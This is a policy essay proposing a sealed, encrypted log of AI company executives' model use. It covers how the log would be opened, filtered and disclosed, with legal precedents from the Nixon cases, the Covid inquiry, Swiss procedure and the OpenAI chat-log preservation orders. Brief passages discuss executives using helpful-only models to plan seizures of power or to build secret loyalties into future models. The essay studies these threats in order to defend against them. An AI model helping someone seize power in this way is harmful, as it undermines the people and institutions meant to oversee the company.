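| 1 | Brandt files a written request with the page attached. The custodian stops anyone from destroying the keys to the chief executive's entries. |
| 3 | The certifier approves the opening of three days of entries and delays notice to the chief executive. |
| 4 | Three key holders help to decrypt those entries. |
| 5–6 | A filter reviewer reads them and proposes what to release. |
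| 7 | The chief executive gets notice and can object until day 10. |
| 12 | The deputy certifier rules on disputed sessions. |
| 13 | Investigators read the released sessions. |
| 15 | The board votes on the merger. |
| After the case | The readers destroy their copies, and the company discloses that an opening took place. |

### What the request has to show

The request should name the executive, the alleged misconduct and the evidence, and specify the accounts, dates and subject the investigators want. The certifier checks that the email is genuine and that the complaint fits one of the triggers. A complaint that a chief executive had openly proposed a weaker board, and nothing more, would fail because he is allowed to do that. Brandt's complaint passes because the page contains a suggestion to hide the change from the people who have to vote on it.

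In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court also required evidence of need before anyone listened to a leader's private conversations. A special prosecutor wanted tapes of President Nixon's conversations for a criminal trial, and Nixon claimed an absolute privilege to withhold them. The justices unanimously rejected that claim, but they held that the tapes were presumptively privileged and that the prosecutor had to show they were needed for the case before the trial judge examined them.

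Nixon's lawyers argued that a president's advisers would speak less frankly if outsiders might hear them later. The court doubted that infrequent disclosures in criminal cases would have this effect. A chief executive could make the same complaint about a sealed log, and the court's answer would apply only if the log were rarely opened. The precedent is also weaker for a board investigation, because the justices said they weren't ruling on civil lawsuits.

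Nobody can search a sealed log by subject, so the key holders decrypt all entries from the accounts and dates listed in the certificate. The filter reviewer may then pass on only the entries that concern the certificate's subject. In Brandt's case the certifier allows three days, ending with the day of the email. At the chief executive's usual rate, that is 64 sessions, or about 1,900 entries.

### When to tell the executive

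Normally, the chief executive should get notice as soon as the certifier approves an opening. He can then object and write down his explanation while he still remembers the conversation.

After Nixon left office, regulations required officials to give him or his representative prior notice of each authorised access to his presidential records, and to let him attend. Congress had taken custody of about 42 million pages and 880 tapes so that government archivists could separate his private papers from the official ones. It was responding to an agreement Nixon had made that would have let him destroy many of the records, and under which the tapes would have been destroyed automatically if he died. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the screening in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), noting the rules on notice and attendance.

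Unlike Nixon, who had left office, this chief executive still runs the company. Notice wouldn't let him alter the log, but he could rewrite the merger papers, bring the vote forward or pressure the people who received his email. The certifier should be able to delay notice if she records a specific reason, but only until the filter reviewer has finished, so that he hears about the opening before any investigator reads the log. An observer chosen by the certifier could attend the decryption in place of his lawyer.

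The notice shouldn't name Brandt, though this gives him little protection because only four people received the email. For the next year, any dismissal or demotion of those four should require the independent directors' approval.

### The first reading

Decryption should take place on a machine with no network connection, in a room where nobody can copy the text. The machine combines the key holders' contributions and displays the sessions without revealing the key to any entry. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists similar options for auditors who handle sensitive information, including "clean rooms", tiers of access and time limits. In an opening, the filter reviewer and the investigators would have different tiers of access, and everyone's access would expire.

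In the 1974 case, the trial judge filtered the material. The U.S. Supreme Court told him to isolate the relevant and admissible statements, keep everything secret until he released it, and return the rest under seal. Some people wondered whether Nixon would obey, but the White House announced within eight hours that he would, according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Nixon*. Opening a sealed log shouldn't depend on the chief executive's obedience, since outsiders already have the entries and the keys.

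Nixon also objected that the archivists were, in his lawyers' words, "a host of persons whom he does not know and did not select", and his side put the number at over a hundred, plus lawyers, technicians and secretaries. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that his idea of what was private might differ from that of Congress or a judge, and that disinterested archivists could apply the same standard throughout. It also compared the screening to a wiretap, since both require reviewing every conversation to separate the relevant from the irrelevant.

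In a later case, available from Justia, appeals judges explained that the Supreme Court had dealt mainly with custody and screening, and hadn't decided which rules for public access would be constitutional. The Court's ruling supports letting a filter reviewer read the chief executive's private sessions, but it doesn't support publishing them.

The archivists also worked in the executive branch, and the justices trusted them partly because they understood its concerns. A filter reviewer from outside the company understands it less well. She might not recognise the code name of a deal, or know what an agent did when it called an internal tool. An outside engineer could help her, but nobody from the investigating team should, because an investigator who helps with the filtering may learn what the filter is supposed to remove. The *Swiss Criminal Procedure Code* is a poor model here because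 it lets a court appoint police officers as experts to gain access to sealed records.

At 15 minutes a session, one person can read the 64 sessions in 16 hours. Suppose she sorts them like this:

| Subject | Sessions | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the board's powers | 7 | Release without Halden's name or the price |
| Legal advice about that change | 3 | Release only to investigators acting for the company |
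| The merger alone | 31 | Reseal |
| Other business and personnel | 14 | Reseal |
| Private life | 4 | Reseal |
| Unclear | 5 | Send to the deputy certifier |

She might also find something serious that has nothing to do with the complaint, such as a question about whether his brother should buy Halden shares. Requiring her to ignore it would make her help conceal a possible crime, but letting her report anything she disliked would turn every narrow opening into a general search. A reasonable compromise is to let her show that one session to the certifier, who decides whether it would meet a trigger by itself. If it would, the investigators need a new certificate before they can see it.

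### Who decides what is relevant

The chief executive will probably say that he understands his messages best and should decide which ones matter. The British government took a similar position when Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, demanded the WhatsApp messages of former prime minister Boris Johnson and his adviser Henry Cook, along with Johnson's diaries and 24 notebooks. The government's Cabinet Office argued that she had no power to demand "unambiguously irrelevant" material, and it put about a third of the messages it had reviewed in that category. Johnson was willing to hand over everything.

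In *Cabinet Off v Chair of UK Covid 19 Inquiry* (2023), two High Court judges ruled in Hallett's favour. The Cabinet Office's redactions hadn't helped its case. It had marked as irrelevant a discussion of how the police enforced Covid rules at demonstrations after the murder of Sarah Everard, but later accepted that the discussion was relevant.

The judges held that Hallett could examine disputed documents without the Cabinet Office giving up its objection, because she knew about lines of inquiry that the Cabinet Office didn't. She had to return anything irrelevant, and the High Court could settle any remaining disagreement. The Cabinet Office said it wouldn't appeal, according to Mondaq's *Divisional Court rules in favour of Covid 19 Inquiry Chair*. Hallett gave it until 4pm the following Monday to hand over the material, according to Civil Service World's *Court forces Cabinet Office to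 hand over Johnson WhatsApp messages*.

The High Court also accepted that a public inquiry may "fish" for documents by making informed but speculative requests. Investigators shouldn't have that freedom with a sealed log, because the executive wrote the entries on the understanding that nobody would read them without evidence of a specific kind of misconduct.

Hallett both investigated and judged relevance, so she saw the irrelevant messages too. With a sealed log, different people do these jobs. This is better for the executive's privacy, but the filter reviewer knows less than the investigators do. The investigators should give the reviewer a written list of the people, events and documents that interest them, and update it as they learn more. Brandt's list might include the annex, the new committee and the names of the directors most likely to object.

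The reviewer's mistakes will tend to favour the executive. He gets a list of the sessions she proposes to release, so he can object if she includes too much. But if she withholds something important, the investigators won't know it exists, and he has no reason to tell them. The investigators should therefore get an inventory with the time, length and general subject of each withheld session.

The deputy certifier could also check her work. Suppose the filter reviewer wrongly proposed to reseal three of the 49 sessions in the table. If the deputy rereads ten of the 49 at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is only about 50 per cent:

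```
1 − (39 × 38 × 37) / (49 × 48 × 47) = 0.50
```

The deputy could reread all 49 sessions in about 12 hours and find every one they recognise as relevant. But they would then be the second person to read the chief executive's question about the lump in his neck. For an opening this small, the deputy should probably reread the business sessions and skip the four private ones unless the inventory looks wrong.

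### Objections and deadlines

The deputy also rules on the five unclear sessions and releases three. In one of the three, the chief executive asked how many directors the merged company should have. He objects that Halden's bankers raised the question and that it concerns only the merger. The deputy releases the session because the number of seats affects who could outvote the chief executive, but removes a paragraph about the price.

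Both sides may want to argue about a particular passage. In the 1974 case, the U.S. Supreme Court let the trial judge decide whether to ask lawyers for the special prosecutor and the president to help with disputed cuts. The deputy should usually have the investigators argue from the inventory, because showing them the passage would settle the dispute in their favour.

Swiss criminal procedure sets deadlines for this kind of dispute. Under Article 248 of the *Swiss Criminal Procedure Code*, someone whose records the authorities have secured has three days to request a seal on the grounds that the law protects particular items from seizure, as it may protect a lawyer's correspondence. Prosecutors may not inspect or use the records during those three days or while the seal remains in place. According to the law firm Bär & Karrer, prosecutors have 20 days to ask a court to remove the seal.

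Under Article 248a of the *Swiss Criminal Procedure Code*, the person entitled to the records then has ten days to object. If the court can decide from the written arguments, it must rule within another ten days. Otherwise, it has 30 days to arrange a private hearing, where that person must credibly explain why the records should stay sealed. The court rules immediately afterward. Including the earlier steps, the process can take up to 43 days without a hearing and 63 with one.

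That is too slow for Brandt's case, because the board votes in three weeks. But the Swiss rules prevent indefinite delay, and the court's decision is final. Garbarski's *Swiss Supreme Court clarifies that the deadline for opposing an unsealing request* describes a 2025 ruling that the ten days can't be extended, even where legal privilege may cover the documents. A sealed log should have shorter deadlines that are equally firm.

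But missing a deadline should have milder consequences than it does in Switzerland, where someone who doesn't respond loses the seal. An executive who doesn't respond should lose only his own objections. The filter reviewer should still remove the merger price and an employee's diagnosis, because those secrets also belong to other people.

Bär & Karrer also assume that Swiss prosecutors can still skim the records to sort them during the first three days. The rules for a sealed log should forbid this, because even a quick look through the chief executive's sessions could reveal the merger.

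### Release, resealing and disclosure

On day 13, the investigators receive 13 of the 64 sessions. They learn that the chief executive's first question was innocent, because Halden's bankers had asked for a smaller board. But an hour later he told the model to write the change "so that nobody raises it before the vote".

He replies that he only wanted to avoid a long meeting, and that he had planned to brief the directors separately. If one of the resealed sessions contains a draft of that briefing, he should be able to ask the deputy to release it. Otherwise, the investigators might see only the entries that make him look guilty.

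The investigators don't have to reach a conclusion by day 15. They can tell the directors to read the annex carefully before voting, without showing them any log entries. That may be enough to stop the plan, and it keeps the log's contents out of a boardroom argument.

Every access should create a record of who read which session, when and under which certificate. The software can hash this record and send checkpoints to outsiders, as it does for the main log. An auditor can then compare the certificate with the key holders' lists, the custodian's record of what it sent and the machine's record of what it displayed. If the certificate covers 64 sessions and the machine displayed 65, somebody has to explain the extra one. Readers will still remember confidential details they saw, such as a merger price, so they have to be trustworthy.

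Resealing leaves the custodian's encrypted entries unchanged. The machine just destroys the decrypted text and the entry keys it used, because anyone who kept an entry key could read that entry again without asking the key holders. The investigators keep the 13 released sessions until the case and any related lawsuits end. The machine destroys the decrypted text of the other 51 as soon as the time for objections and appeals has passed, and the key holders can decrypt them again if someone obtains a new certificate.

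### Who should do the reading

The filter reviewer goes first, but the company still has to decide who reads what she releases. The obvious candidates have different weaknesses:

| Reader | Relevant knowledge | Independence from the chief executive | Motive to misuse the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | Strategy and past disputes | Weak, since he may be a member and have allies there | Strong, if directors' own seats are at stake |
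| Independent directors | Much the same | Moderate, though he may have recruited them | Strong in a leadership fight |
| Auditor | Records and internal controls | Moderate, since the company pays | Mostly a temptation to be lenient and keep the client |
| Regulator | The law and similar cases | Strong, but it may depend on politicians | Unrelated investigations or political leverage |
| Court | Judging relevance and fairness | Strongest | Little, where judges are independent |
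| Elected employees | The models and the people involved | Weak, since he influences their pay and careers | Loyalty, fear for their jobs or the value of their shares |

A court is the best reader in principle, but it may not be available during an internal investigation. The full board is probably the worst, because it would include the chief executive's allies and enemies, and possibly the chief executive.

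Auditors have more experience with sensitive records. Gomez and colleagues describe an internal audit function that reports directly to the board and is supposed to have unrestricted access to company information. They find that in-house auditors pose less of a security risk than outsiders but raise more doubts about independence. They also cite an earlier warning that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. An auditor is therefore better suited to checking that everyone followed the procedure, which doesn't require reading the entries.

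Elected employees would understand the technical evidence and might reassure colleagues that nobody was covering anything up. But they would learn about their colleagues' pay, complaints and possible dismissal. Employees could instead choose an observer who sees the certificate, the inventory and the access record but not the text of the log.

In Brandt's case even the independent directors have a stake in the outcome, because the complaint is about their own powers. It would help to have two independent directors and an outside lawyer read the released sessions, with nobody reading alone. To choose the lawyer, the company could keep a list of seven vetted candidates who have never worked for it. The directors and the chief executive would each strike two names, and the certifier would draw one of the rest by lot.

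### When one faction wants to open the log

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that the company accused him of being "not consistently candid" with the board. According to one source it cites, the conflict was between those who favoured commercialization, including Altman, and those who favoured OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Three days after the dismissal, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned and the board resigned. He was back by November 22, and of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo was on the new board.

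If OpenAI had kept a sealed log that the board could open whenever it had "serious concerns", the four directors who dismissed Altman could first have read what he had asked the model about each of them. They outnumbered Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, the company's president, who held the other two seats. Within a week of the dismissal, the new board could have opened the log of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had sided against Altman. Each side could have claimed to be investigating misconduct.

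Under the procedure above, the directors would have had to identify a particular statement, not just make a general accusation that Altman wasn't candid, and support the accusation with a document or a second witness. An outside certifier would then have decided whether to open a few days of entries. If the entries were opened, an outside filter reviewer would have withheld Altman's opinions of the directors from them unless those opinions were relevant.

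The procedure would also have been too slow to help either side. The crisis lasted five days, while Brandt's case takes 13 working days to reach the investigators. This delay makes a sealed log hard to exploit in a sudden leadership fight, but it also means employees couldn't have used the log to check the accusation before they signed the letter. The log could only have preserved the evidence for a later investigation.

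The crisis also shows that outside directors aren't necessarily neutral. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman were outsiders, but they were still parties to the fight. About 96 per cent of the staff supported his return, so an employee elected to read his log that week would almost certainly have been on his side. Neither the directors nor the employees should have been able to read the log without someone present who had no stake in the result.

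*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal by a former Google DeepMind researcher, would create a seven-member body to review contracts, with four members from the company's AI research division, two from the unit that sells to governments and one independent expert. The researcher gave the sales unit seats because it was likely to oppose the plan, but barred staff from reviewing their own deals. The proposal is untested and concerns contracts, but the same mix of members with conflicting interests and recusal could work for the log's readers.

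### When a government wants power over the company

A government might also want to read the log for its own ends. Suppose a president demands that the company remove its limits on surveillance, and the chief executive asks a model how to refuse. His log entries would show which threats worry him, how far he might compromise and which directors are ready to give in. Officials could open an unrelated investigation as a pretext to obtain those entries.

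The regulator can't open the log with its single share of the key, but the government could order or threaten the other key holders in its territory. The company could reduce this risk by having no more than two of its five key holders in any one country, so that no government could reach the three needed to open the log on its own. If a government forbade its two holders to cooperate, perhaps because it was plotting with the chief executive, the other three could still open the log.

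A government request should go through the same filter as any other, and the chief executive and the independent directors should be notified unless a judge delays the notice. This protects the company from an ambitious official, but much less from a government that already controls the courts. Such a government could jail the company's leaders until foreign key holders gave in. Spreading the keys across several countries would at least make this coercion slower and harder to hide.

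### Penalties and a public count

Narrow certificates limit the damage a faction can do by misusing an opening. In Brandt's case, it would get 13 sessions instead of the roughly 7,700 that the chief executive holds in a year. Penalties can deter misuse, but ordinary fines won't be enough when control of a company is at stake. If a director has a 50 per cent chance of being caught and fined $2 million, the expected cost is $1 million, a risk the director would take to gain billions from a merger.

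The rules should therefore also deprive abusers of what they hoped to gain. The company could suspend any board vote that relied on improperly opened entries and exclude the directors responsible from a new vote. Readers who leaked an entry would lose their position and fees, and would have to compensate the people harmed. The other key holders would immediately replace any key holder who took part in an unauthorised opening. The company would need to write these penalties into its bylaws and contracts before anyone had a reason to use them.

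Abuse is also easier to notice if the company publishes how often it opens the log. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* would let management overrule the review body, but would require a yearly report telling all AI employees how many times it had done so. The company would also have to give employees 30 days' notice before changing the body's mandate or structure, and disclose any outstanding findings against it. A sealed log could use the same approach, with the number of openings reported to the public as well as employees.

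A company should publish how many openings found no misconduct, because the total number of openings isn't very informative by itself. The U.S. Supreme Court cited a similar figure in the 1977 Nixon case, from an official report showing that more than half the wiretaps judges authorised in 1976 had picked up only non-incriminating conversations. If a high share of openings find no misconduct, the certifier may be accepting weak evidence. If she has refused every request for five years, she may be protecting the executives.

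The report on Brandt's case could list one request, one opening, 64 sessions read, 13 released and notice delayed by four working days, but it should omit the names and the subject. If the company has only a few covered executives, employees may still guess whose log it was, and traders may wonder what prompted the opening. So the company should publish the figures only once a year, and leave out Brandt's case until the merger is public or has been abandoned.

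## Subpoenas, evasion and what would make a company keep the log

The certifier, the key holders and the covered executives have all agreed to the log's rules, but someone suing the company hasn't. Suppose the engineer who revealed the failed safety test loses her job, sues for retaliation and asks for every prompt in which the chief executive mentioned her. The log's rules give her no right to see them, but a judge can order the company to hand them over.

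### Why the seal doesn't bind a court

In a US federal lawsuit, each side can demand material that is relevant, unprivileged and proportionate to the needs of the case. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers anything in the other side's "possession, custody, or control". Katten explains that courts generally treat prompts and outputs like other electronic records. A party may control data on someone else's server if it can retrieve the data. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a court applied similar reasoning to text messages held by an outside service provider.

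The company could make an untested and probably weak argument that it doesn't control the sealed log because it can't decrypt an entry by itself. In *Shcherbakovskiy v. Da Capo Al Fine* (2007), the federal appeals court in New York treated the practical ability to get a document as enough to establish control, and the log's rules give the company a way to request an opening. The judge could also subpoena the custodian and the key holders directly. A key holder abroad might ignore the subpoena, but the judge could penalise the company if it seemed to have sent the keys abroad to keep them from the courts.

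A company that expects a lawsuit must also stop deleting relevant records, even if its normal schedule calls for deleting them. Nobody can tell which entries in a sealed log mention the engineer, so the company has to keep all the entries from the months in question, and the key holders can't destroy their shares of that year's key. A large AI company nearly always expects some lawsuit, so the log's retention limits may rarely take effect for its chief executive's entries.

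### The orders to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do this without an order.

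On May 13, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Three days later, Wang denied OpenAI's request to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyrights.

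The two sides later agreed to end most of this duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume its normal deletions as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and continue saving chats from accounts linked to a list of websites. The preservation order lasted four and a half months, but OpenAI must hold data that it would otherwise have deleted, for as long as the data are needed for the lawsuit.

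The publishers also wanted to read some of the logs. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of them, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), and Wang ordered it to produce a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. Wang rejected that offer, and on January 5, 2026, Stein upheld the decision and dismissed OpenAI's privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

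Removing names helps when a sample covers millions of strangers, but it would do little for a log of twenty executives, since a prompt about dismissing two directors reveals who wrote it. A judge would have to protect the chief executive in other ways, such as limiting the dates, reading the entries privately first or letting only the engineer's lawyers see them. The filter reviewer could do the first reading, but Stein's ruling suggests that a company can't count on a court to accept the filtering method it prefers.

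The relevance requirement offers more protection. OpenAI asked for the logs of ChatExplorer, an AI tool that the Times uses internally, and Wang (2025) refused the request. A company's use of AI doesn't become evidence just because the lawsuit is about AI. But if the chief executive asked a model how to get rid of the engineer, his prompts would be relevant to her case.

Courts can order companies to hand over private writing too. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal, along with 88 million more ChatGPT logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

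### What happens when records disappear

Rule 37(e) governs the loss of electronic evidence in federal civil cases. It applies only if a party should have kept the information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace it. The penalty then depends on what the judge finds:

| Finding | What the judge may do |
|---|---|
| The loss harmed the other side's case | Order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm |
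| The party intended to deprive the other side of the information | Presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against that party |

Carelessness, even gross carelessness, doesn't justify the penalties in the second row.

The publishers want both kinds of penalty against OpenAI. In a motion filed on July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable by compressing them, and that deletions continued after Wang's order. They ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, to find that complete logs would have shown substantial copying, and to tell the jury about the deletions. Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, reported that OpenAI opposed the motion in August and denied violating the order.

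Suppose somebody destroys the keys to the chief executive's May entries after the engineer threatens to sue. The custodian still has the encrypted text, but nobody can read it. If the judge finds that the chief executive had the keys destroyed to keep the entries from the engineer, the jury could assume the entries were damaging.

A sealed log can also protect the company from these penalties. If the chief executive deletes his ordinary chat history, as Changhan Kim did, the sealed copy may replace it. Rule 37(e) then wouldn't apply, because the information wouldn't be lost.

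### Why companies would rather not keep one

The legal risk that Davidson and colleagues mention in a footnote gives companies a practical reason not to create a log at all. A log can be lost or subpoenaed, and the more complete it is, the more useful it is to anyone who sues the company.

Companies have good reason to worry that opponents will use their executives' words against them. According to Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*, filings made public in September 2026 quote OpenAI's head of ChatGPT as calling its products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. They also quote its president, Greg Brockman, replying "ah nice" when he heard that employees had found a way round the Times' paywall. The publishers chose these quotations to help their case, as any opponent with access to a sealed log would.

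As an invented example, suppose a judge opens part of the log in one lawsuit each year, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the entries add $50 million to the settlement. The log would then cost the company an average of $10 million a year. The company may recover part of this when the entries clear an executive, but most of the benefit of stopping a chief executive from seizing power would go to people outside the company.

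Deleting entries quickly would reduce the cost but defeat the log's purpose. If the log kept entries for 30 days and the engineer spoke up five weeks after the board's vote, everything the chief executive had asked before the vote about the failed safety test would already be gone. Quick deletion also carries legal risks. In January 2024, American antitrust authorities updated their standard demands to cover disappearing messages, and the Justice Department warned that failing to produce them could lead to obstruction charges. Katten thinks the same reasoning could apply to AI chats.

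A moderate limit makes more sense. Keeping entries for three years instead of seven would reduce the chief executive's stored entries from about 1.6 million to 690,000, and most plots would probably surface within that time.

Another answer is a law that keeps the sealed log out of ordinary lawsuits, much as federal law restricts the use of cockpit recordings. It could let a judge open the log for a private party only if that party needs the entries for a fair trial and can't get the evidence elsewhere. The law wouldn't affect criminal cases or the log's own triggers.

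The company might delete its ordinary records and leave only the sealed copy, which is protected from subpoena. The law should therefore protect only the sealed copy, and withdraw that protection for any period in which the company broke its duty to keep the originals. It could also withdraw protection for months in which the custodian finds serious gaps, which would give the company a reason to keep the log complete.

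The engineer might lose some evidence under such a law. But if the company would otherwise keep no log, she wouldn't have had those entries anyway, and with the law, other people could at least open the log after a trigger. Congress would have to create the shield, because federal law decides what is privileged in cases based on federal claims. A California statute couldn't have kept a log out of the Times' copyright case, and even an act of Congress wouldn't bind a court in London.

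Courts could also presume that missing records were unfavorable to the company. By itself, this would give companies more reason not to keep a log, because Rule 37(e) penalizes a company for losing records but not for failing to create them. The presumption would help only if a law first required the log. Even then, a court should look for signs that a person caused the gap before applying the presumption, because logging software can drop entries by accident, as SWE-agent did.

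### Going round the log

An executive who knows about the log can take his questions elsewhere. Coverage will always have gaps, but each of the alternatives costs him something:

| Alternative | What he gives up | What trace may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a colleague | The model's speed and skill | A witness |
| A rival company's model | Any advantage of the internal model, and its access to company systems | Chats on the rival's servers, which a court can order it to keep |
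| An open-weight model on his own computer | Probably more ability, and the same access | Files on that computer |
| Planning alone | All help | None |

The executive gives up very little by asking a public model about the two hostile directors. It can explain how boards remove their members, and he could follow its advice without touching the company's systems. The log is therefore a poor safeguard against this kind of scheme if he is careful.

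The log works better against plans that need the strongest model or the company's own machines. An executive can't build secret loyalties into the next generation of models from a laptop at home. If the most capable model runs only on servers behind the recorded gateway, he must either leave a record or use a weaker assistant.

How much the log matters depends on how far the company's internal models are ahead of public ones. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement. If a comparable public model always followed six weeks later, an executive could wait for it and get the same advice unrecorded. The log matters much more for a model that the company never releases, or for a helpful-only version.

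Davidson and colleagues also expect many people who might seize power to be opportunists. In one of their examples, a leader considers a coup only after learning from a superintelligent helpful-only model that it would best serve his goals. They think that removing easy opportunities might prevent most attempts, even if a determined person could still get round the safeguards. They have no data on this, but it is a plausible reason to value a log that a careful plotter could avoid, because an opportunist would already be on the record when the idea first came up.

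The company should also make evasion itself a disciplinary offence. If the chief executive has agreed to do company business only through registered accounts, the board can discipline him for using a private one without having to prove what he asked the model.

### Whether recording discourages honest thinking

Executives use models to test bad ideas and ask questions that would embarrass them in front of colleagues. If they expect a hostile lawyer to read the conversation in three years, they may stop, and the company may make worse decisions.

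Lawyers raise the same concern about recorded board meetings. Sidley's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) warns that recording every remark could discourage candid debate, because someone may later take a hypothetical or a devil's advocate's question out of context. It discusses *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund LP v. Lane*, a Delaware case about a board that had rejected an investor's nominees. According to the official minutes, the directors had adopted a defensive measure to protect shareholders. In an AI transcript, the chairman called it "necessary in order for the board to remain in its position". The court cited the transcripts when it assessed the board's motives, although they didn't decide the case.

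That case explains why directors might want to speak more carefully, but it isn't evidence that they do. The chairman's remark was also more revealing than the minutes, which shows what caution can hide.

Better evidence comes from the Federal Reserve. In 1993, most members of the committee that sets American interest rates learned that the staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed began publishing them with a five-year delay. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared the discussions before and after the change. They found evidence that members became more disciplined but also conformed more, and their measure of influence suggested that the gain in discipline was larger than the rise in conformity.

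A sealed log should have a weaker effect in both directions, because most entries would expire unread, whereas the Fed's members knew that the public would eventually read everything. But committee members were already speaking in front of colleagues, and a chief executive alone with a model may be franker and therefore have more to lose. The chilling effect would also depend on the courts, since executives would have good reason to watch their words if every employment dispute opened the log.

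The custodian already counts sessions, so the company could look for a chilling effect without reading any of them. If the chief executive's monthly total fell from 640 to 400 after the log began, that would suggest he was either thinking less freely or doing some of his thinking outside the logged system. The company couldn't tell which from the count alone, but it would have a reason to ask him.

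### How to bind a company to the log

Even a company that starts a log willingly may want to stop when it becomes inconvenient. The ways of committing to it differ mainly in who can cancel the commitment:

| Commitment | Who can cancel it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A majority of directors | The board |
| Company charter | Directors and shareholders together | Shareholders |
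| Contract with the custodian | The company and the custodian | The custodian |
| Investor contract | The company and the investors | The investors |
| Government contract | The company and the agency | The agency |
| Statute | The legislature | A regulator or court |

A board can repeal a resolution as quickly as it adopts one, so a resolution requiring the log should at least make any change subject to the independent directors' consent. A charter provision is harder to change, but a founder with special voting shares may be able to win the shareholder vote alone. To guard against that, the charter could give a separate foundation a single share whose only power is to veto changes to the log.

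A rich company may find it worth paying damages to break its contract with a custodian. The contract should let the key holders enforce it too, and require the custodian to tell them and the shareholders as soon as entries stop arriving. Investors have more leverage because they can make further funding depend on the log. But they might drop that condition in return for a lower share price, and they may dislike the legal risk as much as the executives do.

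Davidson and colleagues favour government contracts because neither side can change the terms alone. An agency that buys access to a model could require the seller to keep a sealed log of its senior officers' model use, and cancel the contract if the log lapses. This wouldn't help if the officials and the chief executive were plotting together, so the contract should also require the company to notify someone outside both organisations, such as a legislative committee.

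The same paper describes laws as hard to establish but hard to remove, and company policies as easy to establish but easy to remove. A company could reasonably begin before any statute exists, with a resolution and a custodian's contract, and then ask shareholders to amend the charter at their next meeting.

### What existing laws require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act sounds closest to a sealed log. It requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. But the records are meant for tracing risks and monitoring how the systems operate, and a general-purpose model that drafts a chief executive's strategy isn't normally a high-risk system. The article lists minimum contents for the logs only for certain biometric identification systems. To cover executives' model use, it would have to extend to developers' internal use of their own models,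 require the logs to include the prompts and outputs of named senior officers, and put the logs outside the company's control.

According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice all require frontier developers to make and carry out plans for managing the risks of internal use, and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risks. These plans and reports are much more general than a record of what one executive asked a model. All three would need to add a duty to record senior officers' sessions, an independent custodian, and rules for opening and protecting the log.

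A smaller amendment might be easier to pass. It could require companies to state in each risk report whether they record their senior officers' model use, who holds the records and how many sessions the custodian couldn't match. This information would fit in the proposal's existing category of insider-threat indicators, which is intended mainly for confidential submission to regulators.

From January 1, 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. An auditor could compare the log with the gateway's count, but a compliance audit won't test for a sealed log unless the company has a duty to keep one. Miles Brundage, who runs a non-profit that audits AI companies, has raised the idea of companies paying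 for audits without choosing the auditor. A law could also make companies pay for the log's custodian without letting them choose it.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that month that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor and committee could oversee a sealed log, but a general promise of internal controls doesn't oblige anyone to record a chief executive's prompts. The accord would need to name the covered executives, have outsiders hold the records and keys, and give someone the power to enforce the promise.

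A large frontier developer could bind itself now by writing the sealed log into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The company could later remove the log from the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.
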